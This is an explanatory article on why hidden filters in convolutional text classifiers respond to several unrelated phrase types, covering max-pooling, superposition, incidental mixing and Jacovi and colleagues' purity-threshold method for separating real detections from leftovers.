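# Polysemantic Hidden Units in Convolutional Text Classifiers

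## Convolutional text classifiers and what makes a unit polysemantic

A convolutional text classifier is a neural network that assigns a text to a class, such as "positive review" or "negative review", based on short runs of words. Its hidden units are filters, which are blocks of learned weights that score every run of, say, three consecutive words. The network keeps only each filter's highest score in the text and computes the class from those scores alone. An obvious first step in understanding its decisions is therefore to find out what kind of phrase each filter responds to. Often a filter responds to several kinds that have little to do with one another. Such a unit is called polysemantic ("having many meanings"), while a monosemantic unit responds to only one kind of phrase.

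### From words to a class

The standard simple design, with a single layer of filters, comes from *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014). It first replaces each word with a word vector, a list of $d$ numbers, chosen so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. Kim used vectors of 300 numbers that other researchers had trained on 100 billion words of news. Words used in similar ways can still differ in meaning. In those vectors, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good", presumably because the two words fit the same places in a sentence. When Kim let training on movie reviews adjust the vectors, the nearest neighbour became "terrible".

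A window of $\ell$ words then slides over the text, one word at a time. The words inside it form an n-gram, a sequence of n consecutive words. Joining their vectors end to end gives one long vector $\mathbf{u}_i$ for the n-gram that starts at word $i$. A filter $\mathbf{f}_j$ is a list of weights of the same length, and its score for the n-gram is the inner product of the two lists (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results), plus a constant $b_j$ called the bias:

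$$F_{ij} = \langle \mathbf{u}_i, \mathbf{f}_j \rangle + b_j$$

This sum splits neatly by word. The part of the filter that meets the first word of the window is its first slot, the part that meets the second word its second slot, and so on. Writing $\mathbf{f}_j^{(k)}$ for slot $k$ and $\mathbf{w}$ for a word vector,

$$\langle \mathbf{u}_i, \mathbf{f}_j \rangle = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \langle \mathbf{w}_{i+k-1}, \mathbf{f}_j^{(k)} \rangle$$

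so every word adds its own amount to the score, and the amount depends on the slot in which the word stands.

Next comes max-pooling, which keeps the filter's highest score over all n-grams of the text and drops the rest. A function called ReLU replaces the result with zero if it is negative:

$$p_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\max_i F_{ij}\big)$$

The number $p_j$ is the filter's pooled value. Kim applied the non-linear function before pooling, while Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) applied it afterwards in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*. With ReLU, both orders give the same number because ReLU is non-decreasing.

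The pooled values of all filters form a vector $\mathbf{p}$. A linear output layer multiplies it by a weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$, with one row per class, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities:

$$\mathbf{o} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{p}, \qquad P(c) = \frac{e^{o_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{o_{c'}}}$$

Kim's networks had 100 filters for each window size of three, four and five words, so they produced 300 pooled values per text. Jacovi and colleagues used smaller networks, the smallest with ten filters in total.

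An example with invented numbers shows the whole path. The text is "food was very good", each word vector has two numbers, each window covers two words, and there are two filters with zero bias. The vectors are food (0, 1), was (−1, 0), very (1, 0) and good (2, 1). Filter A has the weights (1, 2) in its first slot and (2, −1) in its second, and filter B has (−1, 0) and (−1, −1). Each cell below adds the first word's contribution to the second's.

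| N-gram | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| food was | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| was very | −1 + 2 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| very good | 1 + 3 = 4 | −1 − 3 = −4 |

Max-pooling keeps 4 for filter A, from "very good", and 1 for filter B, from "food was". ReLU leaves both unchanged. Suppose filters A and B have output weights of 0.5 and −0.5 for the positive class, and −0.5 and 0.5 for the negative class. The positive class then gets a score of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, the negative class gets −1.5, and softmax gives the positive class a probability of about 95 percent.

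Filter B counts toward the negative class, but its pooled value comes from "food was", which is not a complaint. Max-pooling always selects the n-gram with the highest score, however poor the match. As Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2014) pointed out in *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences*, it also cannot distinguish a feature that occurs once from one that occurs many times, and it loses the order in which features occur. A review that repeated "very good" five times would get the same pooled value of 4 from filter A.

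### Where text CNNs stand now

Transformers have replaced convolutional neural networks (CNNs) as the leading models for text classification. They relate every word of a text to every other, and they include today's large language models. Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia (2024), in *The Text Classification Pipeline*, call transformers the state of the art and list CNNs among the earlier "foundational" models. Comparisons have shifted to transformers as well. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compares small transformers such as BERT, fine-tuned for the task, with prompted large language models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It finds that the small models match or beat the large ones on four standard benchmarks, at much lower cost and latency.

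Text CNNs are still used where texts are short and budgets matter. In *Operationalization of Machine Learning with Serverless Architecture*, Kandappareddigari, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) describe one they trained at Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment company, to assign customs codes to product descriptions. It reached 98 percent accuracy, compared with 97 percent for a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word, and 95 percent for a plain feed-forward network. They argue that a transformer might do as well but would cost more to train and maintain, though they did not test one. Siino and colleagues mention a 2021 author-profiling contest in which CNNs with essentially a single convolutional layer outperformed transformers, but those CNNs were their own. The recent case for text CNNs is therefore stronger on cost than on accuracy, where the evidence is thin.

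Text CNNs are useful for studying hidden units because one can check directly whether a filter responds to two unrelated kinds of phrase. In Kim's model, a filter with a three-word window has 900 weights and a bias, and a computer can use it to score every three-word sequence in a corpus. Each pooled value comes from one phrase, each phrase score splits exactly into word scores, and the output weights give each filter's exact contribution to each class. Hidden units deep inside a transformer are harder to analyze this way because their inputs already mix information from across the text.

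### The n-gram detector view

For some years, the usual account of these networks was that each filter detects one family of closely related n-grams. Goldberg's *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) gives a good reason to expect this by comparing filters with two simpler designs. Adding up a text's word vectors ignores word order, so "not good, quite bad" and "not bad, quite good" get the same representation. Giving each word pair its own vector preserves the order within the pair, but "quite good" and "very good" then have unrelated vectors, and what the model learns about one doesn't help with the other. A filter has separate weights for each position, so it is sensitive to order. It also operates on word vectors, so if "quite" and "very" have similar vectors, a filter that gives "quite good" a high score must give "very good" a similar one.

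Kalchbrenner and colleagues wrote that a filter "learns to recognise a specific class of n-grams", which suggests that it responds only to related phrases. Their network was deeper than Kim's and pooled several top scores instead of one, but its first layer had 288 comparable detectors, each spanning seven words. They ranked all the seven-word sequences in their validation and test data by each detector's response and printed the top five for four detectors. One list was full of praise and another was full of complaints. The third contained phrases built around "not", and the fourth contained phrases built around "too". The lists look persuasive, but the researchers chose which four detectors to show and printed only the very top of each ranking, so the lists could not have revealed a second kind of phrase further down.

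The other early sources claim less than later readers took from them. Kim wrote only that the network extracts one feature from each filter, which specifies how many numbers the filters produce but not what kinds of phrase produce them. Goldberg's primer says that "ideally" each dimension of the pooled vector will specialise in one sort of predictor, but it reports no measurement of whether this happens in training.

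Jacovi and colleagues, including Goldberg, tested this hope in 2018. They described a common belief, which they credited to the primer, that each filter specialises in one family of closely related phrases, such as "had no issues", "had zero issues" and "had no problems". They examined the filters of small classifiers trained on reviews of films, electronics and local businesses, and concluded that a single filter often detects several distinctly different families.

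The invented filter A illustrates a gap in the reasoning behind the older view. Similar phrases must get similar scores, but dissimilar phrases can get the same score too. Suppose "can't" has the vector (−1, −1), "go" has (1, 1) and "wrong" has (0, −1), and the input to the same network is "can't go wrong". Filter A gives "can't go" a score of −3 + 1 = −2 and "go wrong" a score of 3 + 1 = 4. It also gave "very good" a 4, although most of that score came from the second word, whereas most of this one comes from the first. Filter B's highest score is 0, and the positive class gets about 98 percent. Pooling keeps only the number 4 from either phrase, so the output layer cannot distinguish "go wrong" from "very good".

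### What counts as polysemantic

A unit is polysemantic if it responds strongly to two or more unrelated patterns, where a pattern is a family of n-grams alike in wording, grammar or meaning. Jacovi and colleagues express the same idea by saying that filters are not "homogeneous". The definition covers what a unit responds to, not how it came to do so. Every filter gives some score to every n-gram, so a weak response to a second pattern is not evidence that a unit is polysemantic.

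A unit with one broad meaning is easily mistaken for a polysemantic one, but varied wording in the phrases it detects is not enough to establish polysemanticity. For one detector, Kalchbrenner and colleagues list complaints that include "it fails the most basic test as" and "hood rats butt their ugly heads in". These phrases share no words, but both are disparaging remarks about a film, which suggests that the detector has one broad meaning.

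Unresponsive units can also look polysemantic. If a filter's best score is negative on every text, ReLU sets its pooled value to zero each time and the filter contributes nothing. The ten n-grams with its highest raw scores will probably still look like a jumble of unrelated phrases. A filter can also produce many positive values that carry no information. Jacovi and colleagues found one in their film-review classifier. Discarding the values that were not reliably associated with the filter's own class removed 99.99 percent of its activations without reducing the classifier's accuracy. A jumbled list from such a filter is noise, so counting its phrases as separate meanings would be a mistake.

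Lastly, polysemanticity can be confused with superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by using overlapping directions. If two units store three features, for example, at least one unit must respond to more than one feature. Superposition therefore produces polysemantic units, but it is only one possible cause of them. Suppose two units store two features, $a$ and $b$, the first unit with the value $a + b$ and the second with $a - b$. Both units respond to both features, but there are as many units as features and the features' directions do not overlap, so adding the two values and halving the sum recovers $a$ exactly. Superposition is also much harder to establish than polysemanticity, because it concerns a whole layer and requires some count of the features in it, whereas examining a single filter is enough to find out whether that filter is polysemantic.

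Whether the patterns a unit detects are "unrelated" depends on how they are compared. "Very good" and "can't go wrong" differ in wording and grammar, but both are praise. One of the filters that Jacovi and colleagues trained on Yelp business reviews responded to two such groups, phrases like "am so grateful" and phrases beginning with "go wrong". The filter's window covered only three words, so "go wrong when" excluded the negation before it and sounds like a complaint by itself. Jacovi and colleagues attribute its place in a positive filter to the Yelp data, where "go wrong" overwhelmingly follows a negation such as "can't" or "won't".

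A reader who compares only the words inside the window will call the two groups unrelated, or even opposed, but one who reads the full reviews will find praise in both and may call the filter broad. Jacovi and colleagues counted two patterns because different slots supplied the score in each.

None of these observers is wrong, but the choice of label matters. "Praise" is adequate for saying which class the filter supports, but poor for predicting which other phrases will score high. Someone who relied on it would expect a high score for "highly recommend", which may or may not get one, and would not expect a high score for "things go wrong when it is busy", which contains the three words that the filter scored highly. A single label is justified when it predicts which other phrases will score high and which will not. When two narrower labels clearly predict better than one broad one, it makes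 sense to call the filter polysemantic and to state whether the patterns differ in wording, grammar or meaning.

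## Why one filter comes to detect several patterns

### A sum that acts as an "or"

A filter with a two-word window can give two unrelated phrases the same high score. Suppose the filter has no bias, its weights are (1, 0) in the first slot and (0, 1) in the second, and the vocabulary has four words: refund (4, 0), please (0, 1), totally (1, 0) and useless (0, 4). With these invented numbers, four word pairs score as follows.

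| N-gram | First slot | Second slot | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund please | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| totally useless | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| totally please | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| refund useless | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Most of the score for "refund please" comes from its first word, and most of the score for "totally useless" comes from its second. The four words form 16 pairs, and a pair scores 4 or more only if it begins with "refund" or ends with "useless". The highest-scoring of the other pairs, "totally please", scores 2. With a threshold of 3, the filter therefore acts as an "or". With a threshold of 6, the same weights act as an "and", because only "refund useless" passes.

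The output layer receives only the number, here 5, so it can't distinguish the two phrases, as with "very good" and "go wrong" in the earlier example.

The 8 for "refund useless" may look like an accident of the chosen numbers, but something like it has to happen. If the two phrases swap their second words, the same four contributions remain, so the total stays the same:

$$\underbrace{5}_{\text{refund please}} + \underbrace{5}_{\text{totally useless}} = \underbrace{8}_{\text{refund useless}} + \underbrace{2}_{\text{totally please}}$$

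At least one of the two mixtures must therefore score 5 or more, whatever the weights, so no filter can accept both original phrases and reject both mixtures. In practice this does little harm, because hardly anyone writes "refund useless" and it almost never appears in the training data.

In a filter that Jacovi and colleagues trained on electronics reviews, the word "crt" (an old type of screen) had one of the highest scores in the first slot but appeared in none of the filter's top phrases. They give the same explanation, that if such a word rarely stands next to other high-scoring words, its phrases rarely survive max-pooling, so its score can be high "with no consequence". The best phrases in their reviews scored about 30 percent less, on average, than the best possible combinations of words from the vocabulary.

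Another filter from the same network looks a little like the invented one. Its top phrase was "utterly useless" followed by a full stop, but the highest-scoring word in its middle slot was "refund", at 3.81, compared with 3.49 for "useless". This is only suggestive, because the score for "refund" may matter as little as the one for "crt". Finding out would require checking which phrases score highest in real reviews.

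### How training produces the mixture

The way gradient descent trains a network makes such weights fairly natural. After each text, gradient descent nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the prediction error. Max-pooling lets only the winning n-gram affect the filter, so if that n-gram has the vector $\mathbf{u}_{i^*}$ and a positive score, the change to filter $j$ is

$$\Delta \mathbf{f}_j = \eta \sum_c \big(\mathbb{1}[c=y] - P(c)\big)\, W_{cj}\; \mathbf{u}_{i^*}$$

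Here $y$ is the correct class, $\eta$ is a small step size, and the bracket is the error for class $c$, which is 1 minus the predicted probability of $c$ if $c$ is the correct class and the negative of that probability otherwise. Each step adds a multiple of one phrase to the filter.

When "refund please" produces the highest activation of a negative-class filter in a negative review, training adds some multiple of (4, 0, 0, 1) to the filter. When "totally useless" does so in another negative review, training adds some multiple of (1, 0, 0, 4). Equal amounts of the two add up to a multiple of (5, 0, 0, 5), which is the invented filter apart from its scale. Both phrases help reduce the error on negative reviews, so nothing in this rule restricts the filter to one of them.

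Real training is more complicated, because many phrases affect each filter, the word vectors and output weights change at the same time, and other filters may reduce the error first. Still, the rule shows that a filter can learn two patterns even when there are enough filters to learn them separately. This can happen when two phrases each produce the filter's highest activation often enough in texts of the same class.

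### When sharing costs little

Suppose the invented filter has an output weight of 0.5 for the negative class. Either phrase then adds 2.5 to that class's score. If each phrase had its own filter with the same weight, a review containing only one of the phrases would get the same 2.5. A shared filter can also handle phrases that aren't equally strong evidence. If "totally useless" were a surer sign of a bad review, the filter could score it 7 instead of 5, and the phrase would add 3.5 to the class's score.

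When both phrases occur in the same review, max-pooling passes on a single activation of 5 from the shared filter, which adds 2.5 to the negative class score, whereas two dedicated filters would add 5 in total. But a review that asks for a refund and calls the product totally useless probably contains other signs of displeasure, and one strong complaint may be enough to classify it anyway.

Sharing a filter causes errors when the classes depend on the difference between the phrases. A shop might use the same filter to route messages, sending refund requests to billing and complaints about faulty products to repairs. A message with "refund please" and one with "totally useless" would both produce a 5, so no choice of weights on this filter's output could send them to different departments. Another filter would have to tell them apart.

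The three datasets that Jacovi and colleagues used all have only two classes, positive and negative. This is about the most favourable setting for patterns to share a filter, because many phrases only need to count for or against the positive class. A text CNN with dozens of topic classes might mix fewer patterns per filter, or at least different ones, but we can't tell which from their results.

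### Patterns from opposite classes

Two patterns can share a filter even if they support opposite classes, as long as another filter corrects the result. For example, suppose pattern P activates only filter A, with a pooled value of 5, and pattern Q activates both A and B, each at 5. The network adds the pooled values with weights of +1 for A and −2 for B, and predicts the positive class if the total is positive. P then gives a total of +5 and Q a total of −5, so the network assigns them to opposite classes.

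| Patterns in the text | Filter A | Filter B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 0 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Q | 5 | 5 | 5 − 10 = −5 |
| P and Q | 5 | 5 | 5 − 10 = −5 |

P counts toward the positive class and Q toward the negative one, although both produce the same value in A. A reader who looked only at A's output weight would mistake Q for praise. The last row shows a drawback of this arrangement, which is that P makes no difference when Q is present. If A detected only P and B only Q, with weights of +1 and −1, a text with both would get a total of 0.

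Because of the correction, training also barely pushes A away from Q. If the total is the logarithm of the odds for the positive class, a total of −5 means the network gives a text with Q only a 0.7 percent probability of being positive. The prediction error, which scales every training step, is then nearly zero.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found a related correction in small networks trained to compute the absolute values of their inputs. One hidden neuron served two inputs, with input weights of 2 and −½ and output weights of ½ and 2. The first input therefore disturbed the second input's output by four times its own size, while the second disturbed the first's by only a quarter of its size. Another neuron subtracted more than the larger disturbance, and a final ReLU set the negative result to zero.

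A text CNN has no ReLU after its output layer, so an overcorrection stays in the total. This is fine for Q, which should count as negative. If Q were neutral, B's weight would have to be close to −1 to bring the total back to zero.

### Fewer filters than useful patterns

The best-known general explanation of polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. (In this literature, a feature is a property of the input; here it would be the presence of a pattern.) Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in networks small enough to inspect completely. One network had to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct all five through a ReLU. When every feature was usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs, and at 90 percent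 it kept all five.

Rarity matters because overlapping features interfere with each other only when they occur together. In the absolute-value experiment, with 100 inputs and 40 hidden neurons, every neuron responded to a single input when each input was nonzero 30 percent of the time. At 10 percent, a few neurons mixed inputs slightly, and at 0.1 percent, all of them were highly polysemantic.

A text CNN seems to meet both conditions. Reviewers have far more than ten, or even 300, telling ways to praise or complain, and most of those phrases appear in only a small fraction of reviews. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some neurons must be polysemantic when there are more features than neurons.

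That conclusion depends on the network representing all the features, which it may not do. In the toy model of *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), where all features are equally important, the best solution may represent only as many features as fit without overlap, a larger subset, or all of them, depending on the data and the network's width. A text CNN with ten filters could likewise detect ten patterns cleanly and ignore the rest, so comparing the number of filters with the number of useful phrases isn't enough to predict mixing.

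The tasks also differ, because the toy network had to recover every feature, while a text classifier only has to get the class right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a theoretical result that a single linear map that can recover every combination of active features needs a number of units that grows nearly with the square of how many are active at once. The output layer of a text CNN is a single linear map, so a network that had to identify each of ten telling phrases in a review might need on the order of a hundred filters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But a classifier can merge ten complaints into one number and still classify the review correctly.

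Whether such merging counts as superposition is debatable. Shi and colleagues require that the features' directions overlap and that some decoder can still recover each feature. The refund filter alone fails the second requirement, because no decoder can tell from an output of 5 which phrase produced it. Elhage and colleagues give a simpler test based only on the weights. A layer consisting of this one filter would pass it, because the layer maps two features onto one dimension. The label matters less for explaining why filters are polysemantic than the mechanism, which is that the network has discarded a distinction its task doesn't require.

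Text CNNs also differ from the toy models in using max-pooling. In the toy models, features that occur together add up in the hidden layer. In a text CNN, only the words inside one window add up, and max-pooling keeps only the highest window score, so a review with both complaints still yields a 5. The toy results explain why rare patterns are good candidates for sharing a filter, but their numbers don't carry over to text CNNs.

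### How much of a filter each pattern gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, ask how a network should divide a limited number of units among features of unequal importance. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as the fraction of a dimension devoted to it:

$$C_i = \frac{(\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_i)^2}{\sum_k (\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_k)^2}$$

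where $\mathbf{v}_i$ lists the response of every unit to feature $i$. A feature that overlaps with no other gets a capacity of 1, and the capacities of all features together can't exceed the number of units. In the refund filter both patterns have the one-number vector (5), so each gets 625 / (625 + 625) = ½. In the correction example, P has the vector (5, 0) and Q has (5, 5), which gives P a capacity of 0.5 and Q one of 0.8. Together they use 1.3 of the two available dimensions.

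Their toy network has a single output, which makes it more like a class score than the reconstruction model is. The correct output is a sum of squares, $y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its importance, and the network has to approximate it with too few squaring neurons. If one neuron serves two features, it computes

$$(x_1 + x_2)^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + 2x_1x_2$$

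The last term is a response that the correct answer doesn't contain, and it appears only when both features are present. Like the excessive score of "refund useless", this error has little effect overall as long as the combination is rare.

The best allocation in this model depends on the features' kurtosis, a measure of how much a quantity is given to rare, extreme values. With a kurtosis $k$ of 3 or less, every feature gets either a full dimension or nothing. Above 3, features of middling importance share dimensions, namely those in the range

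$$\frac{2\lambda}{k-1} < v_i < \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is a cut-off that depends on how many features compete for the units. Features above the range get a dimension to themselves, and the network ignores those below it.

A phrase that is either present or absent has a kurtosis above 3 if fewer than about 21 percent of texts contain it. A phrase found in 1 percent of texts has a kurtosis of about 98, and if all phrases were that rare, the sharing range would run from about $0.02\lambda$ to $\lambda$. Nearly all useful n-grams are rare in this sense, so under this account a text CNN should have a few dedicated filters for its most valuable patterns and much sharing among the others.

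That expectation is plausible, but it depends on independent features, neurons that square their inputs and a loss that penalises any deviation from the correct number. A classifier's score can be too high or too low as long as the predicted class is correct. Training therefore puts less pressure on the classifier to separate patterns within a class than the theory assumes, even when filters are plentiful. The correction example, which leaves 0.7 of a dimension unused, would be wasteful in the model of Scherlis and colleagues, but it could persist in a classifier because the predictions are already correct.

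### Mixing by accident

Filters start with random weights, and some will happen to respond slightly to several useful patterns. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) argue that training can strengthen this coincidence and make it permanent, even if there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. They call the result incidental polysemanticity.

A simple count shows how often to expect it. If each of $n$ patterns begins closest to one of $m$ filters at random, any two patterns have a chance of $1/m$ of landing on the same filter, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

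$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}$$

If each of 50 patterns is assigned to a filter at random, the number of pairs that share a filter is on average about 122 with ten filters, 24 or 25 with 50 filters, and about 4 with 300. Having more filters than patterns therefore reduces chance overlaps but doesn't rule them out.

Lecomte and colleagues found that about half of such collisions survived in their experiments. They trained networks to reproduce $n = 256$ features through hidden layers of $m = 256$ to 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell roughly as $n^2/4m$, which gives 64 for the narrowest layer and 4 for the widest. In the surviving pairs, the two features pushed the shared neuron in opposite directions, so a ReLU at the output could separate them.

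A filter in a text CNN can't use opposite signs to separate two patterns, because its output after pooling and ReLU is never negative. The nearest equivalent is a collision between two patterns of the same class, which the classifier doesn't need to tell apart. The experiments also relied on a penalty that pushed each feature toward a single neuron, and each input contained only one feature, so two features on the same neuron never appeared together. The standard text CNN has no such penalty, several of its filters may learn the same phrase, and a review contains many phrases. The collision count is therefore a reason to expect some accidental mixing in a text CNN, but a poor estimate of how much.

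### Mixing without superposition

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns against inferring superposition from polysemantic units. Accidental mixing is one reason, and another is that features can have separate directions that don't line up with the units, as in the earlier example of two units that store $a + b$ and $a - b$.

In a purely linear layer, training doesn't favor any particular alignment between features and units, because the next layer can undo any rotation. Elhage and colleagues point out that a ReLU acts on each unit separately, which favors features that line up with units. Max-pooling also acts on each filter separately, so misalignment is a weaker explanation for polysemanticity in a text CNN than in a word vector, whose individual entries usually mean nothing.

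Polysemanticity can still occur when there are as many filters as patterns. Suppose only one of the features $a$ and $b$ is present at a time, with a strength of 5. The two units give 5 and 5 for $a$. For $b$ they give 5 and −5, which ReLU turns into 5 and 0. These are the values for Q and P in the correction example, so that example is such a case. The output layer can recover P by subtracting B from A.

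Some of the mixing may come from the word vectors. A standard text CNN gives each word form one vector, whatever its meaning in the sentence. Shi and colleagues describe a 2018 proof by Arora and colleagues that, in an idealised model of text, the vector of an ambiguous word is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses, with common senses weighted more heavily. If "sharp" raises a filter's score when it praises a picture, it will also raise the score in a warning about metal edges. The neighbouring words can raise or lower the total, but they can't change how much "sharp" contributes.

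*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises this problem for transformers, where a neuron may seem to respond to several concepts only because the same word expresses them all. Transformers can adjust a word's representation to its context before it reaches the neuron. A one-layer text CNN can't, so ambiguous words seem an even more likely source of mixed responses there. But ambiguity can't explain why one filter detects both "refund" and "useless", or any other pair of patterns with no word in common.

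### What text CNNs can tell about these causes

Shi and colleagues note that no one has measured how much each of these explanations contributes in a trained model. For text CNNs, the number of filters is an obvious place to start, because the explanations imply different effects from changing it.

| Cause of mixing | With more filters | After retraining from new random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Too few filters | Mixing largely disappears once there are enough for the useful patterns | Similar patterns tend to share again |
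| Accident | Mixing declines in proportion to the number of filters | Different patterns share |
| No need to distinguish patterns of one class | Mixing may persist | Groupings may change but stay within a class |

Jacovi and colleagues trained networks with 10 and with 50 filters, but they don't compare how many patterns each filter detected at the two sizes. They note in a footnote that with more filters, each filter's class agrees less closely with the network's decision. This would happen even if every filter were monosemantic, because each filter has less influence on the decision when more filters contribute to it.

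Evidence from other networks suggests that width matters. Shi and colleagues report that Kong and colleagues (2026) reduced polysemanticity in small logic tasks by splitting neurons into sparser ones, and that the same change improved the accuracy of convolutional networks. But higher accuracy doesn't show that the convolutional units became less polysemantic.

The text-CNN evidence also provides little information about how often patterns of opposite classes share a filter. Before looking for families of phrases, Jacovi and colleagues discarded scores that did not reliably indicate the filter's own class. In the correction example, P and Q give filter A the same score, so no threshold could keep one and drop the other. If enough texts contained Q, the procedure would classify A as uninformative, and the mixture would not appear in the results. Their finding that filters mix patterns still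 holds, but their method could mostly find only patterns that support the same class.

In their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues often saw a neuron with one primary feature and weaker secondary ones, so that its highest activations belonged almost entirely to the primary feature. By contrast, the Yelp filter that responds to both "am so grateful" and "go wrong" has nearly equal top scores for the two families of phrases. Its best phrase of the first family, "was super intriguing", scores 10.0, and its best of the second, "go wrong bringing", scores 9.9. Jacovi and colleagues chose this filter as an illustration, so it can't show which arrangement is more common.

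Theories also differ on which patterns should share a unit. Elhage and colleagues found that networks most readily let features interfere when those features never occur together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes mixing to features that frequently do occur together. It concerns sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features, so the two results are not in direct conflict. In a text CNN, one would need to count co-occurrence separately within windows and within reviews. Patterns that share a filter should rarely fall inside the same window, where their strong words would combine into something like "refund useless". They could appear in the same review quite often with little harm, since max-pooling would keep only the higher score.

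## Telling a filter's real detections from leftovers

Max-pooling picks an n-gram from every text, however poor the match, so a filter's picks are a mixture of real detections and leftovers. Jacovi and colleagues give an example from a ten-filter network trained on electronics reviews. A customer wrote that a product fits perfectly, is very well made and offers good protection, and the network classified the review as positive. Six of the ten filters count toward the negative class, but the review contains no strong complaint, so these filters pick whatever scores highest, in one case "good protection". One positive filter and one negative filter pick the same three tokens, a full stop followed by "very well", but the word scores add up to 5.78 in the positive filter and 1.41 in the negative one.

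Jacovi and colleagues call an n-gram accidental if it supplies a filter's pooled value only because nothing else in the text scored higher, and deliberate if its score is high for that filter. ReLU doesn't remove accidental n-grams with positive scores, because it only blocks negative values. In the example, the word scores add up to a positive number in all six negative filters.

### Finding the threshold

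The procedure of Jacovi and colleagues begins by giving each filter a class identity, which is the class to which its largest output weight points:

$$c_j = \arg\max_c W_{cj}$$

Every filter gets one, even if its output weights for the two classes are 0.31 and 0.30. Softmax depends only on differences between class scores, so such a filter has almost no effect on the prediction.

The next step is to run the classifier on a set of texts and record two things for each text $s$: the filter's pooled value $p_{sj}$, and whether the class $\hat{c}_s$ that the network predicts is the filter's own class. The correct class of the text plays no part. Ideally, a single threshold would separate the values that go with agreement from those that go with disagreement. Real values overlap, so Jacovi and colleagues measure the purity of a threshold $t$, which is the share of agreement among the values that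 reach it:

$$\text{purity}(j,t) = \frac{\left|\{s : p_{sj} \ge t \text{ and } \hat{c}_s = c_j\}\right|}{\left|\{s : p_{sj} \ge t\}\right|}$$

They then took the lowest threshold that reached a chosen purity, and found that a purity of 0.75 worked well. Here is the calculation for ten invented values.

| Pooled value | Prediction agrees | Purity with the threshold here |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | no | 6/10 = 0.60 |
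| 0.7 | yes | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| 0.9 | no | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| 1.3 | no | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| 1.8 | yes | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| 2.2 | yes | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 2.6 | no | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 3.1 | yes | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| 3.5 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| 4.0 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 |

A purity of 0.75 gives a threshold of 1.8. This threshold excludes the four lowest values, including the 0.7 that agreed, and keeps the 2.6 that disagreed.

Purity doesn't rise steadily with the threshold, so a small change in the required purity can have a large effect. If the required purity were 0.85, the threshold would jump to 3.1 and exclude seven of the ten values. Real analyses use many more texts, but the code that Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg published works on a random sample to save time, so a second sample is worth drawing to see whether the thresholds change.

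Purity is calculated over all values above the threshold, so high values that agree with the prediction can hide lower ones that don't. Suppose a filter has 90 high values that all agree with the prediction, followed by 30 lower ones that never do. The purity of all 120 is exactly 0.75, so the threshold falls at the bottom of the second group and includes all 30 of its values. Calculating agreement separately for each range of values would reveal this.

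A purity of 0.75 is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the network predicts the class overall. With evenly split reviews, that is about half the time. If a network predicted the positive class for 80 percent of texts, a positive filter with random scores would have a purity of about 0.8 with no threshold. With ten equally common topics, the chance level would be 0.1, and 0.75 would be a strict requirement. Jacovi and colleagues say in the notes to their code that they haven't tested it extensively on more than two classes.

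### Does the classifier need the leftovers?

To test the idea, Jacovi and colleagues trained classifiers on three collections of reviews, each evenly split between positive and negative. MR has about 10,000 short film reviews, mostly single sentences or snippets. Elec has 200,000 training and 25,000 test reviews of electronics, and Yelp has 560,000 training and 38,000 test reviews of businesses. Both the 10-filter and the 50-filter networks used windows of two, three and four words. Each word vector had 50 numbers. Training started from existing word vectors and adjusted them.

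In the trained network they then replaced ReLU with a function that lets a value through only if it reaches its filter's threshold:

$$\text{threshold}(x, t_j) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge t_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Using a purity of 0.75 on MR discarded about 44 percent of the pooled values, and accuracy went up slightly. The paper reports similar results for Elec and gives none for Yelp.

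Filters lose very different shares of their activations. The uninformative filter that lost 99.99 percent kept about one value, if the calculation covered all 10,000 or so MR texts. Nearly any useless filter can meet the purity requirement at some point in the ranking, because a single top-ranked text whose label matches the filter's class gives a purity of 1. Jacovi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a filter's coverage, the share of values that pass, with its purity.

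Leftovers can affect a prediction, so a 2019 workshop report, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, goes too far in summarising the result as showing that activations below a certain value "do not affect prediction". In the invented network from the beginning, filter B's pooled value of 1 came from "food was", an obvious leftover. Setting it to zero raises the probability of the positive class from about 95 to about 98 percent, so the leftover had a harmful effect. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, make this objection, that accidental n-grams "still influence the classifier decision".

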